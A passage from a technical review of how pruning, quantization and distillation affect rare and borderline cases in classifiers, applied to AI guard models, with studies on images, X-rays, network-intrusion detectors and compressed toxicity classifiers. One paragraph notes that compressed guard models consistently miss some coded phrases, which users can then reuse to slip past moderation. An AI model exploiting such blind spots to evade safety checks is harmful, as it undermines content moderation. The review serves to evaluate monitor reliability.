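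The study's evidence on age is stronger. Among people without the "young" label, false positives rose from 3.18% to 4.32% and false negatives from 24.47% to 33.13%. Among young people, false positives rose from 2.59% to 2.67% and false negatives from 21.35% to 28.57%. Both rates rose more for the older group, in absolute and relative terms. Age also accounts for most of the headline result about men. False positives doubled among older men, from 1.12% to 2.25%, but barely changed among young men, from 0.81% to 0.86%. Networks that confuse grey hair with blond would produce this pattern, though the researchers did not test for that confusion.

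### Rarity or difficulty

Rare classes are often difficult as well, so a larger loss on them could be due to either property. Paganini (2020), in *Prune Responsibly*, tried to separate the two with 120,906 pruned networks, which covered four architectures, eight image datasets and seven pruning techniques. She fitted a regression that predicts a class's accuracy after pruning. Leaving out the controls for dataset, architecture and technique, it has the form

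accuracy after = (effect of sparsity) + C × accuracy before + E × representation + F × entropy.

Representation is the class's share of the training set minus the average share. Entropy measures how much the pixel values in the class's images vary, as a stand-in for visual complexity. Accuracy before pruning accounts for how difficult the class already was.

E was positive and F negative, both clearly significant. When two classes have the same complexity, sparsity and pre-pruning accuracy, the rarer one tends to end up with lower accuracy. Rarity and complexity therefore each matter even after allowing for the other. The size of the effect is harder to judge. The regression uses almost a million class accuracies, but these are repeated measurements of only about 200 classes, so statistical significance is easy to reach. Several of the datasets are also nearly balanced and contain no truly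 rare class.

*How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (Holste, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used two collections of chest X-rays in which some findings have fewer than 100 training images and others more than 70,000. The researchers trained 30 networks on each collection and pruned them without further training. For each disease, they recorded the smallest share of weights removed at which average precision had dropped by a fifth. This share was generally higher for more common diseases. Its rank correlation with disease frequency was 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other, where 1 would mean a perfect match between the two orders. Average precision, averaged over all diseases, did not fall significantly until 60 to 65% of the weights were gone.

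The five rarest diseases were also 3 to 15 times as common among the images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed most. Bad labels are a less likely explanation here than on ImageNet, because six radiologists fully agreed with the label on 55% of these images and 57.5% of the others, a difference well within chance for a sample of 240.

One weakness is that the losses are relative. If the network already detects a disease poorly, a small absolute drop can amount to a fifth of its average precision for that disease. Similarly, a small absolute increase could raise the false positives for men by half.

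*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) found the link with rarity under all four pruning methods it compared on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Performance on rarer conditions generally fell earlier and further, but the severity varied widely between methods. Networks pruned by SNIP, which keeps the weights to which the training error is most sensitive, declined gradually and sometimes even improved on individual conditions at low to moderate sparsity. Networks pruned by removing their smallest weights collapsed at high sparsity. However, only the SNIP networks were trained on the medical images after pruning, so the comparison does not show whether the choice of weights or the later training limited their losses.

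Difficulty can also vary within a class. Paganini pruned a small network for reading handwritten digits until only 1.4% of its weights remained, and average accuracy fell from about 97% to 78%. The test set records who wrote each digit. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for the three groups of writers, which included high-school students and government employees, but for one writer it fell from 100% to 47.7%. That writer is an extreme case, but strongly tilted digits lost more accuracy than upright ones in all three groups. Measuring accuracy only by digit or by group of writers would not have revealed these differences.

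### How much compression it takes

In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) also used CelebA and found that networks can lose most of their weights with little added bias. They trained a network to predict all 40 facial attributes together, trained for longer, and removed the smallest weights from the network as a whole, whereas the earlier CelebA study had pruned layer by layer. With 95% of the weights removed, average accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 90.4% for the uncompressed network.

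Their main measure is bias amplification. For an attribute that is more common in one group, it is

(the group's share of people predicted to have the attribute) − (the group's share of people who have it).

If women are 80% of the people wearing earrings in the test photographs and 85% of those the network labels as wearing them, bias amplification is 0.05. In the networks trained on all 40 attributes, bias amplification rose only slightly until sparsity reached 90 to 95%, then more steeply. The attributes with the most bias at the highest sparsities were mostly those with the most bias before pruning.

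In networks trained on one attribute at a time, like those in the blond-hair study, pruning by contrast hardly affected bias amplification, which was already high before pruning. For the attribute "oval face", bias amplification with respect to sex was 0.15, compared with 0.04 in the network trained on all attributes. A developer could therefore add more bias by choosing a different training task than by pruning.

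These results are reassuring about stereotyping but less so about missed cases. Bias amplification depends only on the mix of people among the positive predictions, so it stays the same if the network finds a tenth fewer positives in every group. In the networks trained on all attributes, predictions of the less common value of an attribute did fall, from 0.90 times its actual frequency without compression to 0.81 times at 99.5% sparsity. Iofinova and colleagues also left out the rarest combinations of attribute and group, those with fewer than about ten test cases.

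The researchers reset the threshold for each attribute so that the network predicted it as often as it occurred in the validation data. This reduced bias amplification at every sparsity and almost eliminated it at sparsities up to 90%, without requiring them to know anyone's sex or age. They also found that exemplars were mostly images on which the uncompressed network was already uncertain, with a score between 0.1 and 0.9. So part of the apparent forgetting is a shift in scores that were already near the threshold.

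The pruning recipe can matter as much as the amount pruned. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of small models that detect attacks in network traffic, concludes that most of the damage to individual classes comes from a layer-by-layer recipe that developers can replace, and a smaller part from lost capacity.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic architecture as a language model, and trained it further to recover accuracy. As a control, Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same extra training. That training alone shifted the accuracy of individual ImageNet classes by about 5.3 points (one standard deviation), and pruning 70% of the weights shifted it by a further 5.7. At this moderate sparsity, anyone who compared the pruned network only with the original would mistake changes caused by the extra training for effects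 of pruning.

At 90% sparsity, the differences between classes were mostly real, and two pruning methods damaged largely the same classes. But overall accuracy had fallen to 61.5%, from 81.6% in the control, so the problem would have been obvious. Among previously known predictors of a class's accuracy loss, the number of training images was weaker than the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the class's images would still change the weights if training continued. ImageNet's classes are similar in size, so this is weak evidence about rare classes in other datasets.

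Quantization, the method operators of guard models are most likely to use, has received less attention in this literature. *CropCop* (2026) reports on a quantized model that sorts plant images into 120 classes. Accuracy fell by only 0.05 points, while classes with fewer than 100 training images lost an average of 2.56 points of macro-F1. Critics of overall scores would expect this pattern, but several classes have only 7 to 30 test images, so one or two errors can change their F1 sharply. Classes with 100 to 199 training images also lost slightly more, 2.78 points. When every class counts equally, accuracy fell by 0.48 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.10 to a gain of 0.11.

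### The first two premises, for images

Premise 1, that compression changes some predictions far more than others, is true of heavily pruned image classifiers. On ImageNet at 90% sparsity, the unevenness is far beyond chance, and different pruning methods affect the same classes. Quantization to 8 bits, which is closer to how operators compress guard models, has a detectable but modest uneven effect.

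The evidence for Premise 2, that the changes fall mainly on neglected cases and make detection worse, varies by kind of case. It is strongest for classes that are rare in the training data. The X-ray studies find a consistent link between a class's frequency and how much its detection suffers, though mostly under severe pruning and often without the retraining that a careful developer would add. For unusual examples of a common class, the tests with noisy photographs and tilted digits also support the premise, but the ImageNet exemplars include bad labels as well as real losses. The evidence is weakest for minority groups. Older people in CelebA lost more than young ones, but the best-known result, about men, reverses when the measure changes from false positives to missed cases.

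## Why compression might cost rare cases more, or less

Compression will damage guard models as it does image classifiers only if the same causes are present. Researchers have proposed several causes, which would have different effects. If pruning removes neurons that respond to few inputs, detection of rare harms should suffer most. If rounding shifts scores slightly, it should mainly change verdicts on borderline texts, whether common or rare. And if a smaller model memorizes less, it might even treat some groups better.

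### Groups whose loss rises steeply

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived an upper limit on how much pruning can hurt a group. They measured harm by the loss, the number that training minimizes, which is high when a model gives the right answers low probability. Let R be the rise in a group's average loss after pruning, and d the distance between the old and new weights (the square root of the summed squared changes). Then

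R ≤ g × d + ½ × λ × d² + (smaller terms of order d³).

Here g is the length of the group's gradient. It measures how fast the group's loss rises when the weights move slightly in the worst direction. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the group's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and measures how quickly that slope gets steeper.

Suppose a common group has g = 0.01 and λ = 1, and a rare group has g = 0.19 and λ = 4. If pruning moves the weights by d = 0.3, the limit is 0.003 + 0.045 = 0.048 for the common group and 0.057 + 0.180 = 0.237 for the rare one. If d is 0.1, the limit falls to 0.006 for the common group and 0.039 for the rare one.

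A small group can have a large gradient because training stops where the gradient of the average loss over all examples is zero. The groups' gradients, weighted by group size, must then cancel. If two groups make up 95% and 5% of the data, the smaller group's gradient must be 19 times as large. Tran and colleagues checked the link between group size and gradient size by adding repeated copies of men's photographs to a collection of faces that was balanced by sex. Men had the larger gradient at first and the smaller one after enough copies were added.

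The Hessian depends more on the classifier's uncertainty than on the group's size. For a classifier with score f, Tran and colleagues show that each example adds to the upper bound on λ in proportion to f(1 − f), plus a term that grows with the error. The value of f(1 − f) is 0.248 for a text scored 0.55 and 0.010 for one scored 0.99. Subtly worded harms could therefore have a large λ even if they are common.

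In their main illustration, a network sorted faces by ethnicity. White people made up 42% of the photographs and a mixed group labelled "Others" made up 7%. Pruning hardly affected accuracy on White faces, apart from a rise at high sparsity, but it sharply reduced accuracy on "Others". The unpruned network was already much less accurate on "Others", however, so this result doesn't separate the effect of group size from the effect of how hard the group is to classify.

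The theory has gaps too. The proof about group size covers only two groups. With three, the two larger groups' gradients can cancel each other, leaving the smallest group with no gradient. If a network fits all its training data closely, every gradient is tiny, so even one 19 times as large as another may be negligible.

A more basic limitation is that the formula gives only a maximum, because it assumes that the weights move in the worst direction for the group. When two groups' slopes cancel, a small change in the weights that raises one group's loss lowers the other's. If pruning moves the weights in a direction unrelated to either slope, the gradient term is as likely to lower the small group's loss as to raise it. The gradient argument therefore predicts larger changes in loss for small groups, in either direction. The curvature term is more likely to increase loss, and it matters most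 under heavy compression because it grows with d².

The derivation assumes only that the weights change slightly, so it also applies to rounding. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) uses one second-order expansion for both pruning and quantization. But rounding usually moves the weights less than pruning does. For example, rounding the weights 0.75, 0.26, 0.04 and −0.33 to 4 bits, with a step of 0.1, moves them by a distance of 0.08, while pruning the two smallest in magnitude moves them by 0.26. This makes the curvature term about ten times as large for pruning.

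### Specialized neurons and average importance

The rule that Fedorov and colleagues used to choose which neurons to prune can be written as

importance of neuron k = average of (h_k)²,

where h_k is the neuron's activation on an input from the calibration data.

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on the 0.1% of inputs that contain a certain coded threat, and 0 on all others. Its importance is 0.001 × 10² = 0.1. Another neuron has an activation of 0.5 on every input, so its importance is 0.5² = 0.25. The rule removes the first neuron before the second, although the guard model may need the first to recognize the threat. The second carries no information about the input, because its activation never changes.

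The specialized neuron outscores the other one if its trigger appears in more than 0.25% of calibration inputs. Self-harm made up 0.64% of the prompts in the original Llama Guard dataset, so a neuron that responded to all of them with an activation of 10 would score 0.64 and be kept. If a developer calibrated on live traffic in which only 0.05% of messages concerned self-harm, the same neuron would score 0.05 and be removed.

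A small calibration sample can miss rare cases by chance. If 0.1% of texts contain the coded threat, a random sample of 128 texts has an 88% chance of containing none. *Frequency Matters* (2026) proposes that small random samples leave out rare words, so pruning removes the parts of a model associated with them. Samples with a more varied vocabulary did lead pruning to remove different weights. But the number of rare words in a sample did not significantly predict the compressed model's performance, while the sample's entropy, a measure of its overall variety, had a correlation of 0.94 with performance. These results are better evidence for using varied calibration data than for the idea that pruning removes particular rare-word neurons.

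Two other findings weaken the explanation. Fedorov and colleagues cut about 22% of the model's inner-layer neurons before training it as a guard model, so the later training could teach the remaining neurons to recognize rare harms. Khalid and colleagues found that performance generally fell more on rarer medical conditions even when pruning removed weights at random. Random pruning uses no importance scores, so averaging them cannot be the whole cause.

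Quantization methods that use calibration data to choose how to round also minimize an average error, so rare inputs have little influence on the choice. But rounding seldom silences a neuron completely. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of rare words in heavily quantized small language models, describes Duan's finding that simple rounding blurs most of the internal features it affects and destroys few. A feature's activation statistics predict whether it survives. The study suggests that blurred features may still work on their own but combine less reliably. If so, a guard model might start missing implied threats, which it must infer from several weak cues, before open ones. This is still a hypothesis, because the study did not examine the models' internal features.

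### Rounding noise near the threshold

Rounding shifts each text's score by an amount that looks random from one text to the next. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) models these shifts as Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. Let m be the margin, the distance between the original score and the threshold, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The verdict flips if the noise carries the score across the threshold, which has probability

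P(flip) = Φ(−m / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Margin, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flip | 50% | 31% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

The curve fit two real language models well in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026), which compared it with how often their token choices changed after 4-bit quantization. With σ fitted to the data, predicted and observed flip rates differed by an average of 0.1 percentage points for one model and 0.8 for the other. In near ties, 47% and 51% of choices flipped in the two models.

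Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, measured the noise in a 421-million-parameter classifier that resembles a guard model. Given a text, a question and several possible answers, the classifier assigns each answer a probability. The margin is the difference in log-probability between the chosen answer and the next best. The standard deviation of the noise in this margin was 0.14 with 8-bit weights, 0.43 with 6-bit and 1.30 with 4-bit.

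Suppose a guard model had the same noise and a threshold of 0.5. A coded insult with a score of 0.55 would have a margin of log(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20, and an open threat with a score of 0.99 would have a margin of 4.6. Compression would have an 8% chance of flipping the verdict on the insult at 8 bits and a 44% chance at 4 bits. The chance of flipping the verdict on the threat at 4 bits would be about 0.02%.

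*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) confirms that flips cluster on questions where the model is unsure. For one of the two models tested, the original version's top answer had a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for 98% and 100% of the flips in two 8-bit versions, and 86% and 90% in two 4-bit versions.

A flip can also correct a mistake. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 coded insults that all lie one standard deviation from the threshold. The three rows differ only in how many of the insults the original model flagged.

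| Flagged originally | Lost by rounding | Gained by rounding | Recall afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 127 | 32 | 70.5% |
| 500 | 79 | 79 | 50.0% |
| 200 | 32 | 127 | 29.5% |

Apart from rounding, 159 verdicts change in every row, but recall can fall, stay the same or rise. Noise lowers recall on harms that the original model barely catches and raises it on harms that the model barely misses. It also pushes some harmless texts over the threshold, so a gain in recall may come with more false positives. Most harms that the original model confidently misses stay missed.

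Khan and Tiwari's classifier showed the same balance when 4-bit rounding changed 171 of its answers to 800 questions unlike its training data. Of the changed answers, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 went from wrong to right, and the other 71 went from one wrong answer to another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) explains that accuracy can hold steady because wrong answers have smaller margins and so change more often. On a multiple-choice test, a 4-bit version of Llama 2-70B changed 13.2% of the original model's incorrect answers and 5.0% of its correct ones. If a guard model chooses only between safe and unsafe, every wrong verdict that changes becomes right.

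*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that standard compression methods disturb margins about as much as a change in a generic direction. This gives no reason to expect compressed guard models to lean towards "safe" in general. If a particular model did, lowering its threshold for flagging texts would correct this, but no threshold can undo noise that shifts the scores of harmful and harmless texts in both directions.

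The noise from compression varies unpredictably from one text to another, but it should be the same each time the model sees the same text. Khan and Tiwari reran their uncompressed classifier with different batch sizes and orders, and none of its 2,294 decisions changed. If a quantized guard model starts to miss a coded phrase, it will therefore usually keep missing it, and users who discover this can reuse the phrase.

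This account assumes the quantization works properly. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that margins predict which decisions change under sound 8-bit conversions, but faulty conversions also flip confident ones. In Khan and Tiwari's tests, a standard 8-bit setting changed 30% of decisions, almost entirely because of one layer. Keeping that layer at full precision reduced this to 2.9%. The noise model also fails for some kinds of pruning. When Khan and Tiwari deleted whole layers, a formula based on margins mispredicted the flip rate by as much as nine percentage points.

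### What a distilled student fails to learn

A weighted average can hide a loss in a test score, and it can also guide training away from rare harms. A student model usually minimizes

L = w_1L_1 + w_2L_2 + … + w_KL_K,

where w_k is category k's share of the training texts and L_k the student's average loss on them. Suppose self-harm makes up 1.3% of the texts, as it did for da Cruz Filho and colleagues, and the student's loss on it is 0.5 higher than necessary. That adds only 0.0065 to the total. A student with too little capacity to learn everything can make up for it by lowering its loss on the other texts by 0.0066. Developers can raise the weight of rare categories, and doing so made a large difference to self-harm detection in that study.

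Rare cases count for just as little in the average training loss of a large model trained on the same texts, but the large model has more capacity and so faces fewer trade-offs. The problem for a distilled student is that it sees few rare cases and is also small.

The student also learns its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher scores a coded threat at 0.1, a student that gives the same score has a loss of 0.33, while one that gives a correct score of 0.9 has a loss of 2.08. Unless the developer adds correct labels from another source, training pushes the student towards the teacher's error.

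Khan and Tiwari removed 12 of their classifier's 28 layers and trained the rest to imitate the full model. This training reduced the share of decisions that differed from the full model's from 44% to 9% on the kinds of items used in training, but only from 62% to 45% on unfamiliar questions. The full model answered just 37% of the unfamiliar questions correctly, so many of the differences may not be losses in accuracy. Still, the result suggests that a smaller model trained this way may not learn to recognize a harm that is missing from its training texts, even if the full model can.

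### When a smaller model relies less on shortcuts

Limited capacity can also act as regularization, making a model less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that larger models made more errors on the worst-performing group when training gave minority groups extra weight. The larger models relied on a shortcut that worked for most examples, and they memorized the exceptions. Smaller models learned the feature that determined the answer.

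Suppose 1,000 training texts mention a small demographic group, and 950 are hateful and 50 harmless. A large model can treat the group's name as a sign of hate and memorize the 50 exceptions. It then makes no errors in training but flags new harmless texts about the group. A small model cannot memorize the exceptions, so it has to learn a better cue, such as the insult itself.

It will do so only if the exceptions carry enough weight in training. A model that relies on the name is wrong on 5% of these texts when every text counts equally, but its weighted error is 50% when the hateful and harmless texts carry equal total weight. This agrees with the study's finding that, without extra weight for minorities, models of every size did poorly on the worst group.

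These models were small from the start of training. A model compressed after training has already learned the shortcut, and pruning might erase the memorized exceptions but leave the shortcut. Regularization therefore more plausibly helps distilled students, or models that are retrained for a long time after pruning. Some results from compressed toxicity classifiers on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, fit this explanation.

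*Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026) describes another way pruning could help. In contrastive learning, a model learns to give related examples similar internal representations. If pruning temporarily switches off the neurons that encode a minority feature, the error on examples with that feature rises, and the next training step strengthens those neurons. This requires the neurons to keep receiving updates, so permanently deleting them does not provide this benefit.

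### A causal test with intrusion detectors

Most evidence for these mechanisms is correlational, but in *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas changed one part of the pruning process at a time and measured the result. His detector is a small convolutional network that sorts network traffic into 34 classes, one harmless and 33 kinds of attack. Removing 80% of the weights in each layer and then retraining lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 55.2% and macro-F1 from 0.542 to 0.271. For each of 17 classes, recall fell by at least ten points, and by more than twice its normal variation, in at least three of five trained networks.

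Biswas suspected that the first layer was the cause. It has only 192 weights, in 64 filters of three, and pruning left just 38 weights, so nearly half the filters received no input. The table shows the results of treating this layer differently. In every row except the third, the other layers still lost 80% of their weights.

| Treatment | Loss of macro-F1 | Damaged classes |
|---|---|---|
| First layer pruned like the others, leaving 38 weights | 0.271 | 17 |
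| First layer left whole | 0.013 | 2 |
| Smallest 80% of weights removed across the whole network | 0.014 | 0 |
| 96 first-layer weights left, chosen by size | 0.055 | 4 |
| 96 left, spread over all 64 filters | 0.018 | 0 |
| 96 left, concentrated in 32 filters | 0.212 | 12 |
| 10 left | 0.526 | 25 |

The number of weights in the network cannot explain the collapse. After pruning, a second network with a different design had fewer weights than the detector (5,145 versus 5,823), but its macro-F1 fell by only 0.013 and no classes were damaged. When Biswas cut the second network's input layer to 38 weights, its macro-F1 fell by 0.323 and 18 classes were damaged.

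The collapsed detector also retained most of the information it needed. Its remaining filters relied on running averages that the network uses to rescale its internal values, and a few of these averages were wrong. Recomputing them without changing any weights reduced the loss from 0.271 to 0.039.

About 95% of the damage therefore came from how the recipe treated the small first layer. On a second dataset, with ten classes of traffic, the share was about 75%. On the main dataset, two classes were still damaged when the first layer stayed whole. Both were flood attacks that closely resemble other flood attacks, which suggests that similarity between classes caused the remaining damage. Quantizing the detector to 16 bits, or its final layer to 8 bits, did not change macro-F1.

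A simple attack-or-harmless score would not have shown the collapse. In one of the trained detectors, F1 on that distinction rose from 0.969 to 0.972 after pruning. The pruned detector still flagged nearly all attacks, though often as the wrong kind, and it also flagged 82% of harmless traffic, up from 32%.

This particular failure is unlikely in a guard model, because language models have no comparably tiny input layer. Of the networks Biswas tested, the transformer is the closest to a guard model, and it declined gradually and lost at most 0.096. But the experiments show that the pruning recipe can cause uneven losses, so an evaluator should try another recipe before concluding that the smaller model lacks the capacity for rare classes.

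### Which mechanisms apply to which method

When an operator rounds a finished guard model to 8 or 4 bits, the best-supported explanation for changed decisions is that rounding adds noise, which can flip cases near the threshold. This explanation predicts changes in doubtful cases, whether or not their category is rare. Rarity matters more in pruning, where it acts through the calibration data, and in distillation, where it acts through the training loss.

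| Mechanism | Quantization | Pruning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep loss for small or doubtful groups | Yes, but weights usually move less | Yes | No, because the student has its own weights |
| Importance averaged over calibration data | Only if the method uses such data to choose the rounding | Yes, if it scores neurons or layers by their activity | Only if the student starts as a pruned model |
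| Noise near the threshold | Yes | Partly; deleting layers changes scores less predictably | Not in this form, because the student learns new scores |
| Scarce categories in the training loss | Only with quantization-aware training | Only with further training | Yes |
| Errors copied from a teacher | Only if a teacher guides the training | Only if a teacher guides the retraining | Yes |
| Less reliance on shortcuts | Little reason to expect it after training | Possible with long retraining | Possible with a small student |
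| A starved layer | Not seen at 8 or 16 bits | Yes, when a small layer loses too many weights | No |

Developers often combine compression methods, as Fedorov and colleagues did. If a guard model compressed this way missed more of one kind of harm, several of these mechanisms could be responsible.

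## Evidence from compressed hate-speech and toxicity classifiers

Before developers turned language models into guard models, websites screened comments with smaller classifiers trained to separate toxic or hateful text from harmless text. Many of these are versions of BERT, a model of about 110 million parameters that Google released in 2018. They do nearly the same job as guard models, and researchers have pruned, quantized and distilled them, so the results can show whether the findings about images also hold for text. But these classifiers usually have only two or three labels, with no separate categories for harms such as self-harm.

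### Eighteen compressed versions of BERT

Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024) ran the broadest test in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* They applied 18 compression settings to BERT, trained each version from five random starts and measured worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where a model does worst). In CivilComments, the toxicity dataset, the subgroups combine the label (toxic or harmless) with whether the comment mentions an identity such as female, Muslim, Black or White.

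The other two datasets are not about toxicity. In MultiNLI, the classifier predicts whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the subgroups depend on the answer and on whether the second sentence contains a negation word. In SCOTUS, it sorts US Supreme Court opinions by topic, and the subgroups also separate liberal from conservative decisions. The table gives accuracy in percent for the full model and seven of the compressed versions.

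| Version of BERT | CivilComments, overall | CivilComments, worst group | MultiNLI, overall | MultiNLI, worst group | SCOTUS, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.96 | 52.22 | 82.58 | 64.06 | 50.36 |
| DistilBERT (67 million parameters) | 92.90 | 50.42 | 80.14 | 58.40 | 46.40 |
| BERT-Tiny (distilled, 4 million) | 92.04 | 54.26 | 64.90 | 19.26 | 0.00 |
| 20% of attention heads pruned | 92.80 | 56.64 | 82.08 | 61.24 | 44.00 |
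| 80% of attention heads pruned | 92.76 | 52.94 | 78.78 | 52.64 | 33.30 |
| 8-bit, post-training, dynamic | 92.48 | 36.96 | 76.74 | 58.48 | 3.34 |
| 8-bit, post-training, static | 92.40 | 35.16 | 77.98 | 57.64 | 16.36 |
| 8-bit, quantization-aware training | 92.50 | 60.24 | 79.44 | 57.26 | 43.20 |

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that relate words to each other. They hold a minority of BERT's weights, so pruning 80% of the heads removes only a fifth of the model's parameters. Static quantization uses calibration data to set the step sizes for values passing between layers in advance, while dynamic quantization sets them as each text comes in.

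Worst-group accuracy fell in 16 of 18 settings on MultiNLI and 17 of 18 on SCOTUS, but it rose in 11 of 18 on CivilComments, where even BERT-Tiny beat the full model.

The exceptions on CivilComments matter more to operators of guard models, because they include both forms of post-training quantization. These methods lowered worst-group accuracy by 15 and 17 points, but overall accuracy by only about half a point. Quantization-aware training also lowered overall accuracy by about half a point, but it raised worst-group accuracy by 8 points. An operator who saw only the overall scores, 92.48 and 92.50, would not suspect a 23-point difference in worst-group accuracy between two 8-bit versions of the same classifier.

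The other datasets suggest that CivilComments is a mild test of how compression affects rare cases. Toxic comments make up 11% of its training data, while self-harm makes up roughly 1% of some guard models' training data. MultiNLI has two subgroups that each make up less than 1%, and accuracy on them generally fell as the distilled models got smaller. Pruning 80% of the attention heads lowered MultiNLI accuracy by 3.8 points overall and by 11.4 points in the worst group. SCOTUS is weaker evidence because some of its subgroups have only three or four test cases, so a few errors can reduce worst-group accuracy to zero.

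Gee and colleagues suggest that the full model overfits CivilComments and that compression acts as regularization. Chance may explain some of the smaller gains, such as the 0.7-point gain after heavy pruning of attention heads. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) compared toxicity classifiers of many sizes and found no general link between size and fairness, but it did find large effects from random seeds and the amount of training data.

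### Better detection or more flagging

The full model's worst group, where its accuracy is 52%, must be one of the two toxic groups. Harmless comments that mention an identity make up 35% of the CivilComments test set, and other harmless comments make up 54%. If the full model's accuracy were only 52% on either of these groups, its overall accuracy could not exceed 84%, yet it is 93%. Accuracy on toxic comments is the same as recall, so the full model misses almost half of the toxic comments in its worst group.

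Higher recall could mean that the compressed classifiers are better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, or just that they flag more comments of both kinds. The overall scores help here too, because

extra false flags = extra errors overall + extra toxic comments caught.

If a classifier catches more toxic comments but makes more errors in total, it must be flagging more harmless ones. The next table applies this reasoning to the 15,224 toxic and 118,558 harmless test comments, assuming that recall changed by the same number of points in both toxic groups.

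| Version of BERT | Change in toxic comments caught | Change in harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of attention heads pruned | +670 | +890 |
| BERT-Tiny | +310 | +1,540 |
| 8-bit, quantization-aware training | +1,220 | +1,840 |
| 8-bit, post-training, dynamic | −2,320 | −1,680 |
| 8-bit, post-training, static | −2,600 | −1,850 |

An operator could make a similar trade by lowering the full model's threshold. If its scores are well calibrated, about 45% of the comments it scores between 0.4 and 0.5 are toxic, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would add about 1.2 false flags for every extra toxic comment caught. The lightly pruned version adds 1.3 false flags per extra catch, the version with quantization-aware training adds 1.5, and BERT-Tiny adds 5. The first two therefore have little advantage over lowering the threshold, and BERT-Tiny is a worse classifier that flags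 more comments.

The assumption of equal changes affects the size of these numbers but, for most distilled models, not their direction. Gee and colleagues report that most distilled models became more accurate on both toxic groups while their overall accuracy slipped, which is possible only if they flagged harmless comments more often.

Post-training quantization had the opposite effect, missing about 1.4 more toxic comments for every false flag it avoided. Raising the full model's threshold would have a similar effect. Lowering the quantized model's threshold might therefore restore much of the lost recall, although the study did not test this.

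### Harmless comments that mention a group

A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold can separate a shift in scores from a loss of discrimination. One such measure is AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Ramesh, Chavan and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Model Compression Techniques on Fairness*, trained compressed and full models on Jigsaw, another collection of online comments, and computed three versions of it:

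- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments that all mention a given group.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic ones that don't. A low value means that the classifier scores harmless mentions of the group too high.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless ones that don't. A low value means that it scores abuse mentioning the group too low.

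The table shows these scores, combined over all identity groups, for BERT and for RoBERTa, a model with a similar design.

| Model | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.918 | 0.934 | 0.975 |
| DistilBERT | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| MiniLM (also distilled) | 0.917 | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| BERT, 90% pruned | 0.915 | 0.932 | 0.973 |
| BERT, 8-bit | 0.917 | 0.933 | 0.974 |
| RoBERTa | 0.920 | 0.947 | 0.971 |
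| DistilRoBERTa | 0.901 | 0.921 | 0.971 |
| RoBERTa, 8-bit | 0.918 | 0.943 | 0.971 |

Ramesh and colleagues conclude that compression can harm fairness, and that distillation does so most. They found that the harm is mainly to people who write harmless comments about a group. In DistilBERT, the chance that such a comment gets a higher toxicity score than a toxic comment about something else rose from 6.6% to 10.8%. BNSP AUC, the score most relevant to missed abuse, never fell by more than 0.005. Pruning and quantization barely changed any of the three scores.

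BNSP AUC is a lenient test, though, because its harmless comments never mention the group. A classifier can score well by treating the group's name as a sign of toxicity, even though doing so lowers its BPSN AUC. Combining all the identities could also hide a drop in performance for one small group.

The tiny effect of 8-bit quantization seems to contradict the 15-point loss of recall that Gee and colleagues found with the same kind of dynamic rounding. Both results could be right if rounding lowered most scores but kept the comments in nearly the same order, because AUC depends only on that order. Alternatively, the rounding in the earlier comparison may have been more destructive, since it also cut overall accuracy on MultiNLI by almost six points.

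Removing layers also leads to more flagging of harmless posts. In *DIKé project*, Velcin describes experiments that he, Irina Proskurina and Guillaume Metzler ran on HateXplain, a collection of Twitter and Gab posts labelled hateful, offensive or neutral. They removed two, four or six of the 12 layers in BERT and RoBERTa, or up to three of the six layers in the distilled versions, and trained the models on the posts. For each of ten communities, they tested whether the score on posts mentioning that community changed by a different amount than the overall score.

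They conclude that removing any layer makes the classifier less fair, even when overall performance hardly changes. The pruned models tended to label neutral posts as offensive or hateful if the posts mentioned a targeted community. This supports the claim that compression has uneven effects, but it is not evidence that pruned classifiers miss more abuse. The test set has only 1,924 posts, so results for the less common communities are probably imprecise.

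None of these experiments went below 8 bits. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) prompted general-purpose language models to label comments from a Jigsaw toxicity dataset. Llama 2-7B's accuracy fell by 14% when they quantized it to 4 bits, whereas most combinations of model and task lost 1 to 4%. They don't report results by group. An operator who looked only at the overall score would at least notice a drop that large.

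### Why distillation studies disagree

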